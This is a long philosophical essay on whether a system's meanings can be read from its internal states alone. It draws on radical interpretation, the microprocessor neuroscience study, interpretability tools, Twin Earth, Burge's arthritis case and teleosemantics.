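# Whether a System's Internal States Reveal Their Meaning Without Observing Its Behaviour in the World

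## The question and the kinds of evidence

Brains, artificial neural networks and computer chips all have internal states, such as a pattern of neural firing, the numbers in a network as it processes a sentence, or the voltage on a wire. Many of these states seem to be about something. A burst of firing in a rat's brain may stand for a place, and a pattern of numbers in a language model may stand for Paris. Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its meaning. Neuroscientists and AI researchers face a practical version of the problem, because they can now record some systems' internal states in great detail and want to know what the recordings mean. The question is whether they can find out by examining these states alone, or must also disturb the system or watch it act in the world.

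Suppose an engineer has an electronic device with no labels or manual. She also has its full circuit diagram and a record of the voltage on every wire at every moment, and she wants to know what the high voltage on one wire stands for. It could be a digit of a bank balance, part of the position of a character in a game, or only a timing pulse that synchronizes the other components. The diagram shows which components the wire feeds, but it does not obviously show that anything in the device concerns money or games.

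The case is close to a real one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to data from the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers and game consoles. They had this kind of access because an earlier project had photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 of its transistors in a simulator, which gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, at about 1.5 gigabytes per second. Since engineers designed the chip, Jonas and Kording could check each conclusion against the right answer, which nobody can yet do for a brain.

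### Vehicles and contents

Philosophers call the two parts of the engineer's question the vehicle and the content. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries a meaning, such as the lines on a map. The content is what the vehicle is about, or what it represents as being the case. For the map, this is the territory. ("Content" and "meaning" are interchangeable here.) The engineer has the vehicle but doesn't know its content.

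AI researchers often use the word "feature" for both a representation and what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post on AI interpretability, collects examples from two influential papers. They use "feature" sometimes for something inside a network, connected to other features by weights, and sometimes for something in the picture that the network detects, such as a cat's whiskers. The confusion matters because finding where a network encodes dogs differs from finding out whether it represents dogs at all, or merely fluffy things.

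Content also has to be more specific than a topic. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition does not determine whether the system has it as a goal, a belief or a supposition.

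Some internal states are stored structure, such as the connections between neurons or a network's weights, which are the connection strengths that training sets and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Others are passing activity, such as the firing of neurons or a network's activations, which are the values its units take while it processes a particular input. Chalmers links these to the familiar difference between standing beliefs and current judgements. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and the counterpart of that belief in a neural network would lie in the weights. A judgement someone is making now would correspond to activations. A recording of an afternoon's activity may therefore miss most of what a system believes, because most of it was not active during that time.

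### Lewis, Davidson and Chalmers on interpretation from scratch

In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) gave the problem a form that later writers still use. He imagines an interpreter who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system but, at first, nothing about his mind. Lewis states the task as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." The rest is Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences.

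P contains much more information than the engineer's file. It covers Karl's movements, the light and sound he absorbs, every particle in his body and his whole physical history. It also covers how these facts causally depend on one another, including what would have happened had things gone differently. Lewis's interpreter therefore starts with information that a real investigator could get only by following Karl for years and experimenting on his brain, so Lewis is not saying that a good enough brain scan reveals the mind.

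Lewis relies on six common-sense principles to get from P to the rest. Two of them provide most of the constraints on beliefs and desires. The Principle of Charity requires the interpreter to credit Karl with the beliefs that a reasonable person would have formed from Karl's evidence, including mistaken ones. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, for example, the interpreter should attribute to him some reason for raising it. The other four principles connect these attitudes to language. They require, for instance, that the meanings the interpreter assigns make Karl and his conversation partners broadly truthful. The interpreter therefore relies heavily on Karl's behaviour and life history, even in the version of the problem that puts no limit on physical knowledge.

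Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who introduced the term "radical interpretation" in 1973, gave his interpreter far less information than Lewis did. According to Chalmers, Lewis starts from the physical facts, while Davidson starts from the behavioural ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Davidson's procedure. The interpreter observes what a speaker utters and what is happening nearby, and may assume that the speaker holds the uttered sentences true. If a stranger repeatedly says "Es regnet" when it is raining around her, the interpreter hypothesizes that the sentence is true just when it is raining, and keeps testing this on new occasions.

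What a person says depends both on what her words mean and on what she believes. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) bars the interpreter from starting with detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so the interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together. To do this, the interpreter follows Davidson's version of the principle of charity and makes the speaker as intelligible as possible. Davidson accepted that rival interpretations could still fit all the behaviour, a version of what his teacher W. V. O. Quine called the indeterminacy of translation. Lewis regarded Davidson's problem as part of his own and suspected that it was badly underdetermined when taken alone.

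But Davidson's interpreter, unlike the engineer, can see the rain. Access to the surroundings is separate from the contrast between inner facts and outer behaviour, which is how the difference between the two philosophers is usually described. The same issue of access arises with AI.

Chalmers adapts the problem to machines under the name "computational interpretation". The task is to work out a system's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes from its algorithm and computational states, "plus relevant environmental facts". For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that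 move, and the move. A full log might be infinite, since anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it, so Chalmers suggests recording only active or important attitudes.

The exercise was never practical for Karl, nor did Lewis intend it to be, but it nearly is for AI because engineers can read every weight and activation. Chalmers includes the phrase about environmental facts because, on the most popular theories, content depends partly on a system's surroundings. He suggests giving the interpreter these facts where they are available, and otherwise settling for a thinner kind of content that depends only on the system's internals. The log would then read "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". If some purpose requires more than this thinner content, engineers cannot complete the log from the machine's internals alone.

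### A ladder of evidence

An investigator can have five kinds of evidence about a system, which reach progressively further from the mechanism at rest.

| Kind of evidence | In a brain | In an artificial neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Static structure | A map of neurons and their connections | The weights and the layout of the network |
| Passively recorded activity | Recordings of neurons firing | Saved activations |
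| Intervention | Stimulating or silencing chosen cells | Changing chosen activations or weights |
| Behaviour in a test | A task that an experimenter sets | A benchmark or a staged scenario |
| Behaviour in the natural environment | An animal foraging where its species lives | Ordinary use by real customers |

The kinds of evidence are not listed in order of quality, and an investigator can use one kind without first using those before it. Davidson's interpreter, for example, works from behaviour without examining the speaker's brain.

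Passive observation means recording or inspecting a system without changing anything in it. This report uses "non-invasive" in the same sense, which differs from the medical one. An electrode in the cortex is medically invasive, but it counts as passive here, or nearly so, if it only records. A magnetic pulse through the scalp needs no surgery, but it is an intervention because it alters the brain's activity.

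The game chip illustrates the uses and limits of different kinds of evidence. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) notes that a wiring diagram shows which parts of a system can influence each other. Biologists have had such a diagram for the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but it has not by itself fully explained how the worm turns sensation into behaviour. When an algorithm sorted the chip's transistors by their connections, it found several apparent types, although the chip physically has only one. The simulator could not have been built without the chip's wiring diagram, but the diagram did not bring Jonas and Kording close to understanding how the processor works.

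Recorded activity was also hard to interpret. Neuroscientists often plot how strongly a cell responds as some property of the world varies, and a strong preference suggests the cell has something to do with that property. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose switching closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. The five they display have no direct role in setting that brightness; the correlation probably reflects differences between stages of the game. A more successful method compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording recognised the match by comparing the results with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Without such a list, our engineer would have found regular pulses but could not have identified them.

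Jonas and Kording then intervened on the chip, disabling transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all the games. Only one game needed some of the remaining transistors, which might lead someone to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in addition, that one game's start-up happens to require. The damage might have been easier to interpret if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

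Their evidence about behaviour was thin because the games only booted. Nobody played them, as the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware for a joystick. This chip is normally used with a player and a television, and in that setting it would be fairly easy to guess that some internal state tracks the score.

It is uncertain how much this shows about brains. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too quickly from a chip that a few people designed, and the failure of the standard methods does not show that every method must fail. They also asked how the chip computes, which is a slightly different question from what its states mean.

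### The main tools for neural networks

The corresponding field in AI is mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks in relation to their behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. Three of the field's tools are most relevant to this question.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a labelled property from a network's activations, for instance whether an input picture shows a cat. If the probe succeeds, information about cats is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Someone must also already know which pictures show cats to train the probe.

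A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent each pattern of activations with a few active units from a very large set, and to rebuild the original pattern from them. It needs no labels in advance, but a person or another model must later examine what activates each unit and name it. Chalmers reports that in one study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest autoencoder had 34 million units, and one much-discussed unit responded especially to the Golden Gate Bridge.

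Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the change in output. For example, researchers might scramble the words "Eiffel Tower" so that a model no longer answers "Paris", then restore the original activations at different places to see which ones bring the answer back.

Probes and sparse autoencoders analyse passive recordings, while patching intervenes on the system. According to Barez and colleagues, work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations. They add that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information.

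### What fixes content and what reveals it

The discussion so far has involved two questions: what makes a state mean what it does, and what evidence would let an observer find out what it means. Lewis said explicitly that he was asking only the first. He used his all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?"

Lewis (1983) gives an example in which the answers differ in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, a later comment on his own paper. Texas Instruments mass-produced a calculator called the 58C. A certain hardware state of the 58C, S, counts as having the number 6099241494 in memory register 17 because of the causal role S plays in these machines. Suppose one 58C is defective, so that it can still enter S, but S no longer plays its normal role. An engineer who studied only this machine would have no reason to connect S with that number,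 whatever measurements and experiments she made. Lewis holds that S still means the number in this machine, because the machine is a 58C and S has that meaning in 58Cs generally. The content of S therefore depends partly on other calculators, and the engineer would have to examine them or find the manual to discover it.

Someone who only wanted to predict the broken machine might reject this verdict and say that register 17 no longer holds any such number. Lewis allows that it may be unclear which kind a thing belongs to, and that its contents are then indeterminate to that extent. Still, he took the case seriously enough to correct his original problem, which he now thought too individualistic for any creature that has others of its kind.

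Even if a state's content depends on the outside world, inspecting the system's internal states might still reveal it. A forester can tell a tree's age from its rings, although the rings do not make the tree old. Similarly, if a state owes its content to the system's history, an investigator might read that content from the internal states alone, provided she already knew how internal states relate to histories in systems of that type.

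The five views in this debate answer different halves of the problem:

- Structure is enough: the pattern of similarities, connections and transitions among a system's internal states, with all labels removed, gives those states their content.
- Environment and history are needed: content depends partly on things outside the system, and in the ambitious version that the philosopher Adam Pautz describes, it reduces to relations of information and biological function between brain and world.
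- Action is needed: a state has content because of the part it plays in guiding what the system does to its surroundings.
- Natural behaviour comes first: an investigator has to know what a system does in the surroundings where it evolved, learned or actually operates before recordings from its insides will make sense.
- One must intervene inside: only by changing a state on purpose can an investigator tell what the system uses it for, as opposed to what it merely correlates with.

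The views about structure, environment and action mainly concern what fixes content, while those about natural behaviour and intervention mainly concern evidence, so some of them can be held together. A philosopher who thinks that evolution gave a neuron its meaning can agree that the best way to discover that meaning is to stimulate the neuron. One who thinks that structure alone fixes content may still need experiments to find out what the structure is.

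## The case that internal structure is enough

Many people would assume that what someone is thinking depends only on what is going on inside her head. Externalism denies this and is now the more popular position among philosophers, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*. The older assumption still has careful defenders, who base their arguments on reasoning, maps or conscious experience and disagree about how much meaning a system's internal structure can provide.

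### Meaning as a role in reasoning

The word "and" suits this view better than almost any other. Suppose an investigator finds a symbol in some system, written here as #, that affects the system's beliefs in these ways:

- If the system believes P and believes Q, it tends to come to believe "P # Q".
- If it believes "P # Q", it tends to come to believe P.
- If it believes "P # Q", it tends to come to believe Q.

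If a symbol # leads a system from one state to another in the way "and" would, it seems reasonable to conclude that # means "and", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out. One might go further and hold that having these effects is all there is to meaning "and". The world contains no object called "and" for the symbol to be in contact with, so an investigator could find everything relevant in how the system's states lead to one another. Philosophers call theories of this type inferential-role or conceptual-role semantics, and *Inferentialism* (Murzi and Steinberger, 2015) describes logical words as their usual test case. On these theories, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, listing all the inferential transitions an expression takes part in would give its meaning.

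In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, the philosopher Ned Block (1986) applies the idea to thought in general. He assumes that thinking involves sentence-like structures in the brain, and gives the example of an internal symbol for "if ... then". Suppose a system contains the sentence "if Felix is a cat, then Felix is an animal". Adding "Felix is a cat" should tend to make the system add "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" should tend to make it add "Felix is not a cat". If the question comes up whether Felix is an animal, the system should start searching for "Felix is a cat". Block includes only the causal relations that matter to inference, decision-making and similar processes. Other effects, such as the ink a printed word may leave on fish wrapped in it, have nothing to do with the word's meaning.

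Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, suggests how this could work for "knowledge", even though philosophers have found counterexamples to nearly every proposed definition of it. People who have the concept make fairly predictable inferences with it. They conclude that someone doesn't know something if it is false or she doesn't believe it. If she has good reasons for a true belief, they usually conclude that she knows it, unless they learn that she was right only by luck. A hierarchy of such rules, in which some override others, could sort most cases without any definition.

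According to Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, an expression's role also includes the effects a thought would have had if stimuli or other states had been different. A recording of the system's activity would therefore miss part of the role if the system never considered whether Felix is an animal.

### Maps and models

Maps suggest another way structure could carry meaning. A map of Scotland represents Scotland because relations among the marks mirror relations among the places. Perth lies between Edinburgh and Inverness, and the dot for Perth lies between the other two dots. Mathematicians call this kind of correspondence a homomorphism. It pairs each place with a mark so that whenever a certain relation holds among some places, a matching relation holds among their marks. The philosopher Chris Swoyer emphasised that someone can measure the map instead of walking the ground,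 because conclusions about the marks carry over to the places. He called this surrogative reasoning.

Robert Cummins, another philosopher who developed the idea, contrasts it with two older explanations of representation in the chapter *Interpretational Semantics*. One was that the mind resembles what it represents by sharing its properties, but a thought about a red square is neither red nor square. John Locke and his successors instead explained representation by covariation, meaning that a state represents whatever it reliably accompanies. Cummins objects that computational theories of mind use representation to explain how a system gets into states that covary with the world, so representation cannot consist in covariation.

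An adding machine illustrates the structural alternative. Pressing "2", "+", "3" and "=" takes the machine through a series of physical states, and if one pairs its keys and displays with numbers, the series mirrors addition. Numbers do not act on the machine, so ordinary causal covariation can hardly explain why its states stand for them.

Some philosophers interpret structural representation as internal to the system, although it seems at first to need the outside world, since a map has to match something. Grabarczyk and Misztal (2017), in *Trends in Contemporary Polish Philosophy of Mind*, explain why. A system can work on its map "off-line", when it is not in contact with the terrain, and might change the map so much that it no longer corresponds to its original target but is still useful for thinking.

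### Narrow content and the duplicate brain

Chalmers would accept a thinner kind of content in a thought log, known as narrow content. It depends only on the thinker's intrinsic properties, which are those the thinker has whatever its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a penny, whose shape is intrinsic but whose location in someone's pocket is not. An exact duplicate of a thinker would have the same narrow content, just as an exact duplicate of the penny would have the same shape.

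Jerry Fodor's *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980) discusses the computational theory of mind, on which mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations. A payroll program, for instance, responds to the form of the symbols in its memory, and would run the same way if they recorded rainfall. If minds are like this, a psychologist can explain why one thought leads to another without considering what the thoughts refer to. Fodor called this research strategy methodological solipsism, and it does not imply that the outside world is unreal.

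Fodor later argued that the content that explains action must be intrinsic, or "narrow". People act as they do because of the content of their beliefs and desires, he reasoned, and a thing's power to produce effects must lie in its intrinsic properties. Tyler Burge, a leading externalist, replied that scientists often identify causal powers by reference to a normal environment. They would distinguish a heart from a similar organ whose function was to pump waste, even if a surgeon could swap them successfully. By the mid-1990s Fodor had given up the idea that narrow content matters to psychology.

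Another argument starts from experience and does not depend on Fodor's view of causes. Suppose aliens build a physical duplicate of someone's brain and connect it to a computer, which feeds it the same signals that the original brain receives from its body. Terence Horgan, John Tienson and George Graham find it plausible that the duplicate would have the same experiences as the person. They also hold that experience by itself fixes some content. If it seems to the person that there is a red apple in front of her, it seems that way to the duplicate too. If both claims are right, at least this content is narrow.

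Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, contrasts experience with a computer file. The same string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on which program opens it. But the brain state of someone who sees a red square could not equally well be an experience of a green triangle, since no outside program has to decode it. Dreams seem to support this, since a dreamer may see streets and faces while lying almost still with her eyes shut. People whom a stroke has left able to move only their eyes can still follow a conversation and have plans and worries, so meaningful states do not seem to depend on current behaviour.

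Integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, leads to a similar conclusion. It identifies an experience with the causal structure of the system that has it, which is roughly how the present state of the system's parts constrains their possible past and future states. According to the theory, consciousness is informative, meaning that each experience is a specific one, and intrinsic, meaning that it exists for the system itself, whether or not anyone observes it. Lässig takes this to imply that the brain must specify the contents of consciousness unambiguously. Andrew Haun and Tononi have used the theory to analyse why space feels the way it does, which they trace to causal relations within the brain rather than to the layout of the outside world. If they are right, the meaning of an experience is its internal structure, without further interpretation.

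### The argument and its premises

These approaches have different starting points, and few of their supporters would accept everything in the others. For the question of what an investigator could learn, they suggest a common argument:

1. Two systems that are exact internal duplicates share at least some content, including the content of their experiences.
2. They share it because their states form the same pattern of relations, or relational structure.
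3. A rich enough relational structure fits only one interpretation, or very few.
4. An investigator can discover this structure by examining the system's insides.
5. Therefore, an investigator who examines the insides thoroughly enough can discover what at least some of the system's states mean.

Premise 1 is fairly plausible for experience, though some philosophers, including William Lycan, reject it even there because they think the way an experience feels can depend on the environment. Dreams and paralysis support the premise less than they seem to. They show that a state can have content without any behaviour at the time, but dreamers have seen streets and faces while awake, and most paralysed people used to move. Their past may have given their states meaning. The alien-built brain has no such past, but it is imaginary, and the argument relies on an intuition about what it would experience.

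It is also unclear how much content internal duplicates share. The argument from experience might cover only perception, although Horgan, Tienson and Graham extend it to beliefs and desires. Gabriel Segal argues that all content is narrow, so duplicates share all of it. The concept of phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning objects, helps to explain what chemists did even though phlogiston never existed. Segal suspects that concepts of real substances explain behaviour in the same way. Most philosophers disagree, largely because of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, in which internal duplicates refer to different liquids.

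Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Duplicate brains have the same wiring and patterns of activity, but they also share their chemistry and everything else inside them, so the thought experiment cannot show that structure is responsible for the shared content.

Chalmers thinks that inferential role can fix the content of most concepts, but only if some basic concepts already have content. He suspects that many of these basic concepts, such as those of colour and consciousness, get their content from direct acquaintance with qualities in experience. He doubts that anyone can fully explain this acquaintance in physical or computational terms. If he is right, content could be internal and still be missing from a complete chart of a system's inferences.

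Supporters of integrated information theory avoid the gap by identifying experience with causal structure, but this only helps people who accept the theory. The theory also implies that a computer that perfectly simulated a brain would not have the brain's experiences, because its chips have a different causal structure. Someone who wanted to know what an artificial neural network experienced, if anything, would therefore have to study the hardware as well as the weights and activations.

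A map without labels illustrates the reasoning behind premise 3. If it shows only two towns, ten miles apart, nothing indicates which is which. If the map also shows a third town, four miles from one and eight from the other, anyone with an atlas of the area can name all three, because only one assignment of names fits the distances. Lässig claims more generally that richer structures constrain interpretation more, and has tested this on small image-recognition networks. But the example depends heavily on the atlas. Without it, the distances would fit any three towns in the world with the same spacing. The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general objection of this kind in 1928. Chalmers points out a version for inferential roles, in which one can exchange the contents of many representations without changing any of their inferential roles.

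A richer role rules out more interpretations, but another drawback is that any two systems are less likely to share it. Block discusses a problem that illustrates this. Suppose that only inferences that hold by definition count towards a word's meaning. Then facts such as "cats can probably purr" don't count, and "cat" ends up with the same meaning as "dog". To separate the two words, the role has to include ordinary beliefs. But then two people who disagree about whether tigers are dangerous may mean different things by "tiger", and changing one's mind about tigers may change what the word means.

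Block responds by replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. Chalmers prefers to count only inferences that need no support from experience, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried" but not the one to "untidy". He admits that these inferences are hard to pick out without already knowing what the concepts mean, and considers this the most serious objection to his approach.

A similar difficulty affects premise 4, even for "and". Consider an electronic component whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. It computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if low voltage does, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Grabarczyk and Misztal mention a related example from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, in which a machine's states amount to "and" or "or" depending on the surrounding social practices. The rules for # avoided this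 problem only on the assumption that the investigator could already tell which states were beliefs.

An inferentialist can reply that belief is itself a role, since beliefs guide further reasoning and action in ways that suppositions do not. This is a good reply, but it requires the investigator to understand how the whole system works before she can interpret one symbol. If the role includes guiding action, she may also have to know what the system's outputs do.

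### Reference and the two-factor reply

Even a complete account of a symbol's role may not reveal what the symbol refers to. Fodor made this point against the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who had explained meaning in terms of procedures for handling internal symbols. Fodor objected that if "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" meant an instruction to look for a certain sentence in a certain book at the New York Public Library, it would not even be a question about Napoleon. However many inferences connect representations with one another, something else seems necessary to connect any representation with Napoleon himself.

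Block accepts this and answers that meaning has two parts. One is conceptual role, which is entirely in the head. The other is the relations between what is in the head and the things it refers to. Suppose two people in different streets each think, "I am in danger of being run over." The thought has the same role in both, which explains why both jump aside. But each is thinking about themselves, so one thought may be true while the other is false. Their shared role works like a rule that gives a referent depending on who is thinking.

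Block argues that the internal part of meaning determines what kind of relation to the world counts as reference. He borrows Saul Kripke's story in which Moses was a travelling fig merchant who made up all the deeds the Bible credits to him. Most people who hear it conclude that Moses did not do those things, not that he never existed. This shows that they use the name for whoever a chain of earlier uses leads back to, even if he does not fit the description. According to Block, this is a fact about how names work in people's thinking, and one can discover it by reflection alone, though which man the chain leads to is a matter of history.

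Gilbert Harman, another defender of conceptual roles, wanted to explain meaning with a single factor. His roles extend outside the body, so the role of the concept "red" includes its involvement in seeing red things. Block replies that the part of such a role inside the body is Block's own internal factor, and the part outside looks like an ordinary theory of reference.

A more basic objection is that the internal part may not be meaning at all. Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction". Taking the world away from meaning may not leave a smaller amount of meaning, just as taking the colour away from redness does not leave colourless redness. Block regards this as largely a dispute about words, and is willing to call the internal part a determinant of meaning. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne go further, holding that every version of internalism is either false or "pointless",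 as Bourget and Mendelovici (2021) report in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*. In one of their examples, duplicates in identical offices both think, "I am in room 250", but only one of them is. If the thoughts have the same content and occur in the same world, that content cannot by itself determine which thought is true.

Chalmers thinks that narrow content can still have truth conditions when it is evaluated from a particular thinker's position in the world. In the case of the two offices, only someone who knows which office each thinker is in can work out those conditions. Block's theory has a similar limit. By studying someone's brain, an investigator might discover that an internal symbol works as a name and refers to whoever is at the start of a chain of earlier uses. She would have to follow the chain to find out that the person was a fig merchant in Egypt.

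## The case that meaning depends on environment and history

History determines which man people mean when they talk about Moses. Externalists make the bolder claim that many ordinary thoughts, such as thoughts about water or arthritis, also get part of their content from outside the thinker. If they are right, someone who examined only the thinker's brain would miss that part.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English speakers there call it "water". But it is not H2O. It is a different compound with a long formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. He then goes back to 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar1 lives on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth, and the reader may suppose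 that they are exact duplicates, down to their feelings and the words that run through their heads. The argument has four steps:

1. In 1750 the two Oscars are in the same psychological state, in the narrow sense that leaves out everything beyond them.
2. Oscar1's word "water" is true only of H2O, and Oscar2's is true only of XYZ.
3. So a speaker's psychological state does not determine what his words are true of.
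4. What a word is true of is part of its meaning, or at least follows from its meaning, so meaning is not entirely in the head.

Taken literally, the first premise is false, because human bodies are mostly water and Oscar2's would be full of XYZ. Putnam says his stories do not depend on exact copies, and another version avoids the problem. In it, pots on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum", and only a metallurgist could tell it from aluminium. Two cooks who know no metallurgy, one on each planet, could then be in the same internal state and still be talking about different metals.

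The second premise is more controversial, because a sceptic could say that in 1750 "water" applied to any clear, drinkable liquid of the right sort, and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. Putnam replies that someone who introduces the word by pointing at a glass and saying "this is water" means it to cover whatever is the same liquid as most of what her community calls water. It may take scientists a long time to find out which samples are the same liquid. An Earth speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. This account is plausible for "water" and "gold", but less so for "drink", which nobody uses with a hidden chemical nature in mind.

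Putnam also uses himself as an example. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two trees were the same, yet his word "elm" referred only to elms. He relied on other people in his community who knew the difference.

However, Putnam says that the two Oscars are in the same psychological state even though they understand "water" differently. That is consistent with the view that their thoughts are alike and only the reference of their words differs, which is roughly the view in two-factor theories such as Block's.

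### Burge's arthritis case

Burge (1979) argues in *Individualism and the mental* that the thoughts differ too. He begins with a man who has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The man also falsely believes that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, he is surprised but gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

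Burge then imagines the same man in a different community. From birth he has the same body, diseases and sensations, makes the same movements, and hears and says the same words at the same times. But in this community, "arthritis" as doctors use it and dictionaries define it covers a wider group of ailments, including some outside the joints.

Burge then judges that the man in this second situation does not believe he has arthritis in his thigh, because neither he nor anyone around him has picked up the concept of arthritis from the word "arthritis". He has some other belief, which may well be true. So the content of his beliefs differs between the two situations, although his whole physical history, described without reference to his community, is the same in both.

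A critic could object that the man never had the concept of arthritis in the first situation. Perhaps he had his own idea of a disease that can affect thighs and was wrong only about what the word means, in which case his beliefs about his body would be the same in both communities. His reaction to the doctor counts against this, because he decides that he was wrong about his thigh. If he had his own idea of the disease, he might have answered that he did have it and had merely used the wrong name. His reaction is not conclusive, because people also defer to experts about words. McKinsey, who replied to Burge in the early 1990s, argues that the case does not show that all ascriptions of belief depend on the social environment, and that what it does show poses no serious problem for individualism, the view Burge was attacking.

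Burge's conclusion is also compatible with saying that thoughts are in the head. *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, contrasts him with Putnam on this point, saying that for Burge the content is inside but outside reality partly determines which content it is. Davidson compared this to sunburn, which is a condition of the skin but counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. A dermatologist could describe the skin perfectly and still not know whether the sun or a lamp had caused the burn.

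Philosophers have not settled the dispute. In a 2009 survey, a bare majority called themselves externalists (Gertler 2012, *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*).

### Dennett's vending machine

A similar change of meaning can happen without another planet or a thinking subject. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes the coin checker of a soft-drink machine built in the United States. A quarter puts the checker into an internal state, Q, and it accepts the coin. Certain worthless metal discs also put it into Q, which counts as an error only because the people who designed, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

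Someone then ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panamanian quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell the two coins apart. The machine goes into the same physical state as before, for the same physical reasons, but Q now means "Panamanian quarter-balboa", and a US quarter counts as a fake.

Dennett follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan and decides when the meaning changes by asking what the machine was chosen to do. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it because it would detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is already a correct detection, even if a counter inside still records ten years of American coins. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once the owners notice that it is useful and start using it.

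Many philosophers would accept all this but deny that it applies to minds. Dennett lists Fodor, Burge, Kripke, John Searle and Fred Dretske among those who think that a machine's states get their meaning only from people, while there is a deeper fact about what a person's states mean. Dennett rejects the deeper fact and regards people as more sophisticated coin checkers. But one could agree that history matters to human thought without going as far as Dennett, provided some kind of history, most obviously natural selection, can give states a purpose that nobody intended.

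### Teleosemantics and the frog

Any theory of content has to allow for error, which is difficult if a state means whatever causes it. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) give the example of a brain state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but that a horse in poor light may also cause. The state could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. The correlations are the same in both cases. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

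Teleosemantics explains misrepresentation by appealing to function. On the standard account, hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state represents the condition it has the function of carrying information about, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that condition. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes teleosemantics as requiring that the mechanism producing the state have the right history of selection and that the rest of the system use the state in the right way.

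The usual test case is the frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some nerve fibres from a frog's eye respond strongly to small dark objects moving across its view. Frogs snap at such objects, including pellets that an experimenter moves past them. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, gives the simplest teleosemantic reading, on which a type of brain activity in today's frogs represents flies if it helped ancestral frogs to multiply by carrying information about flies.

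The flies that frogs evolved to catch were both food and small, dark, moving things, and philosophers disagree about which of these the frog's signal represents. Millikan looks at the parts of the frog that use the signal. Snapping and swallowing helped frogs only when they caught something nutritious, so for her the signal means roughly "food here". Karen Neander looks instead at the part that produces the signal. The frog's visual system cannot detect nutrition and evolved to respond to small, dark, moving things, so for her the signal represents something small, dark and moving. Dretske also based content on what a state has the function of indicating, but he gave special importance to learning during an animal's own life, which instincts like the frog's do not need.

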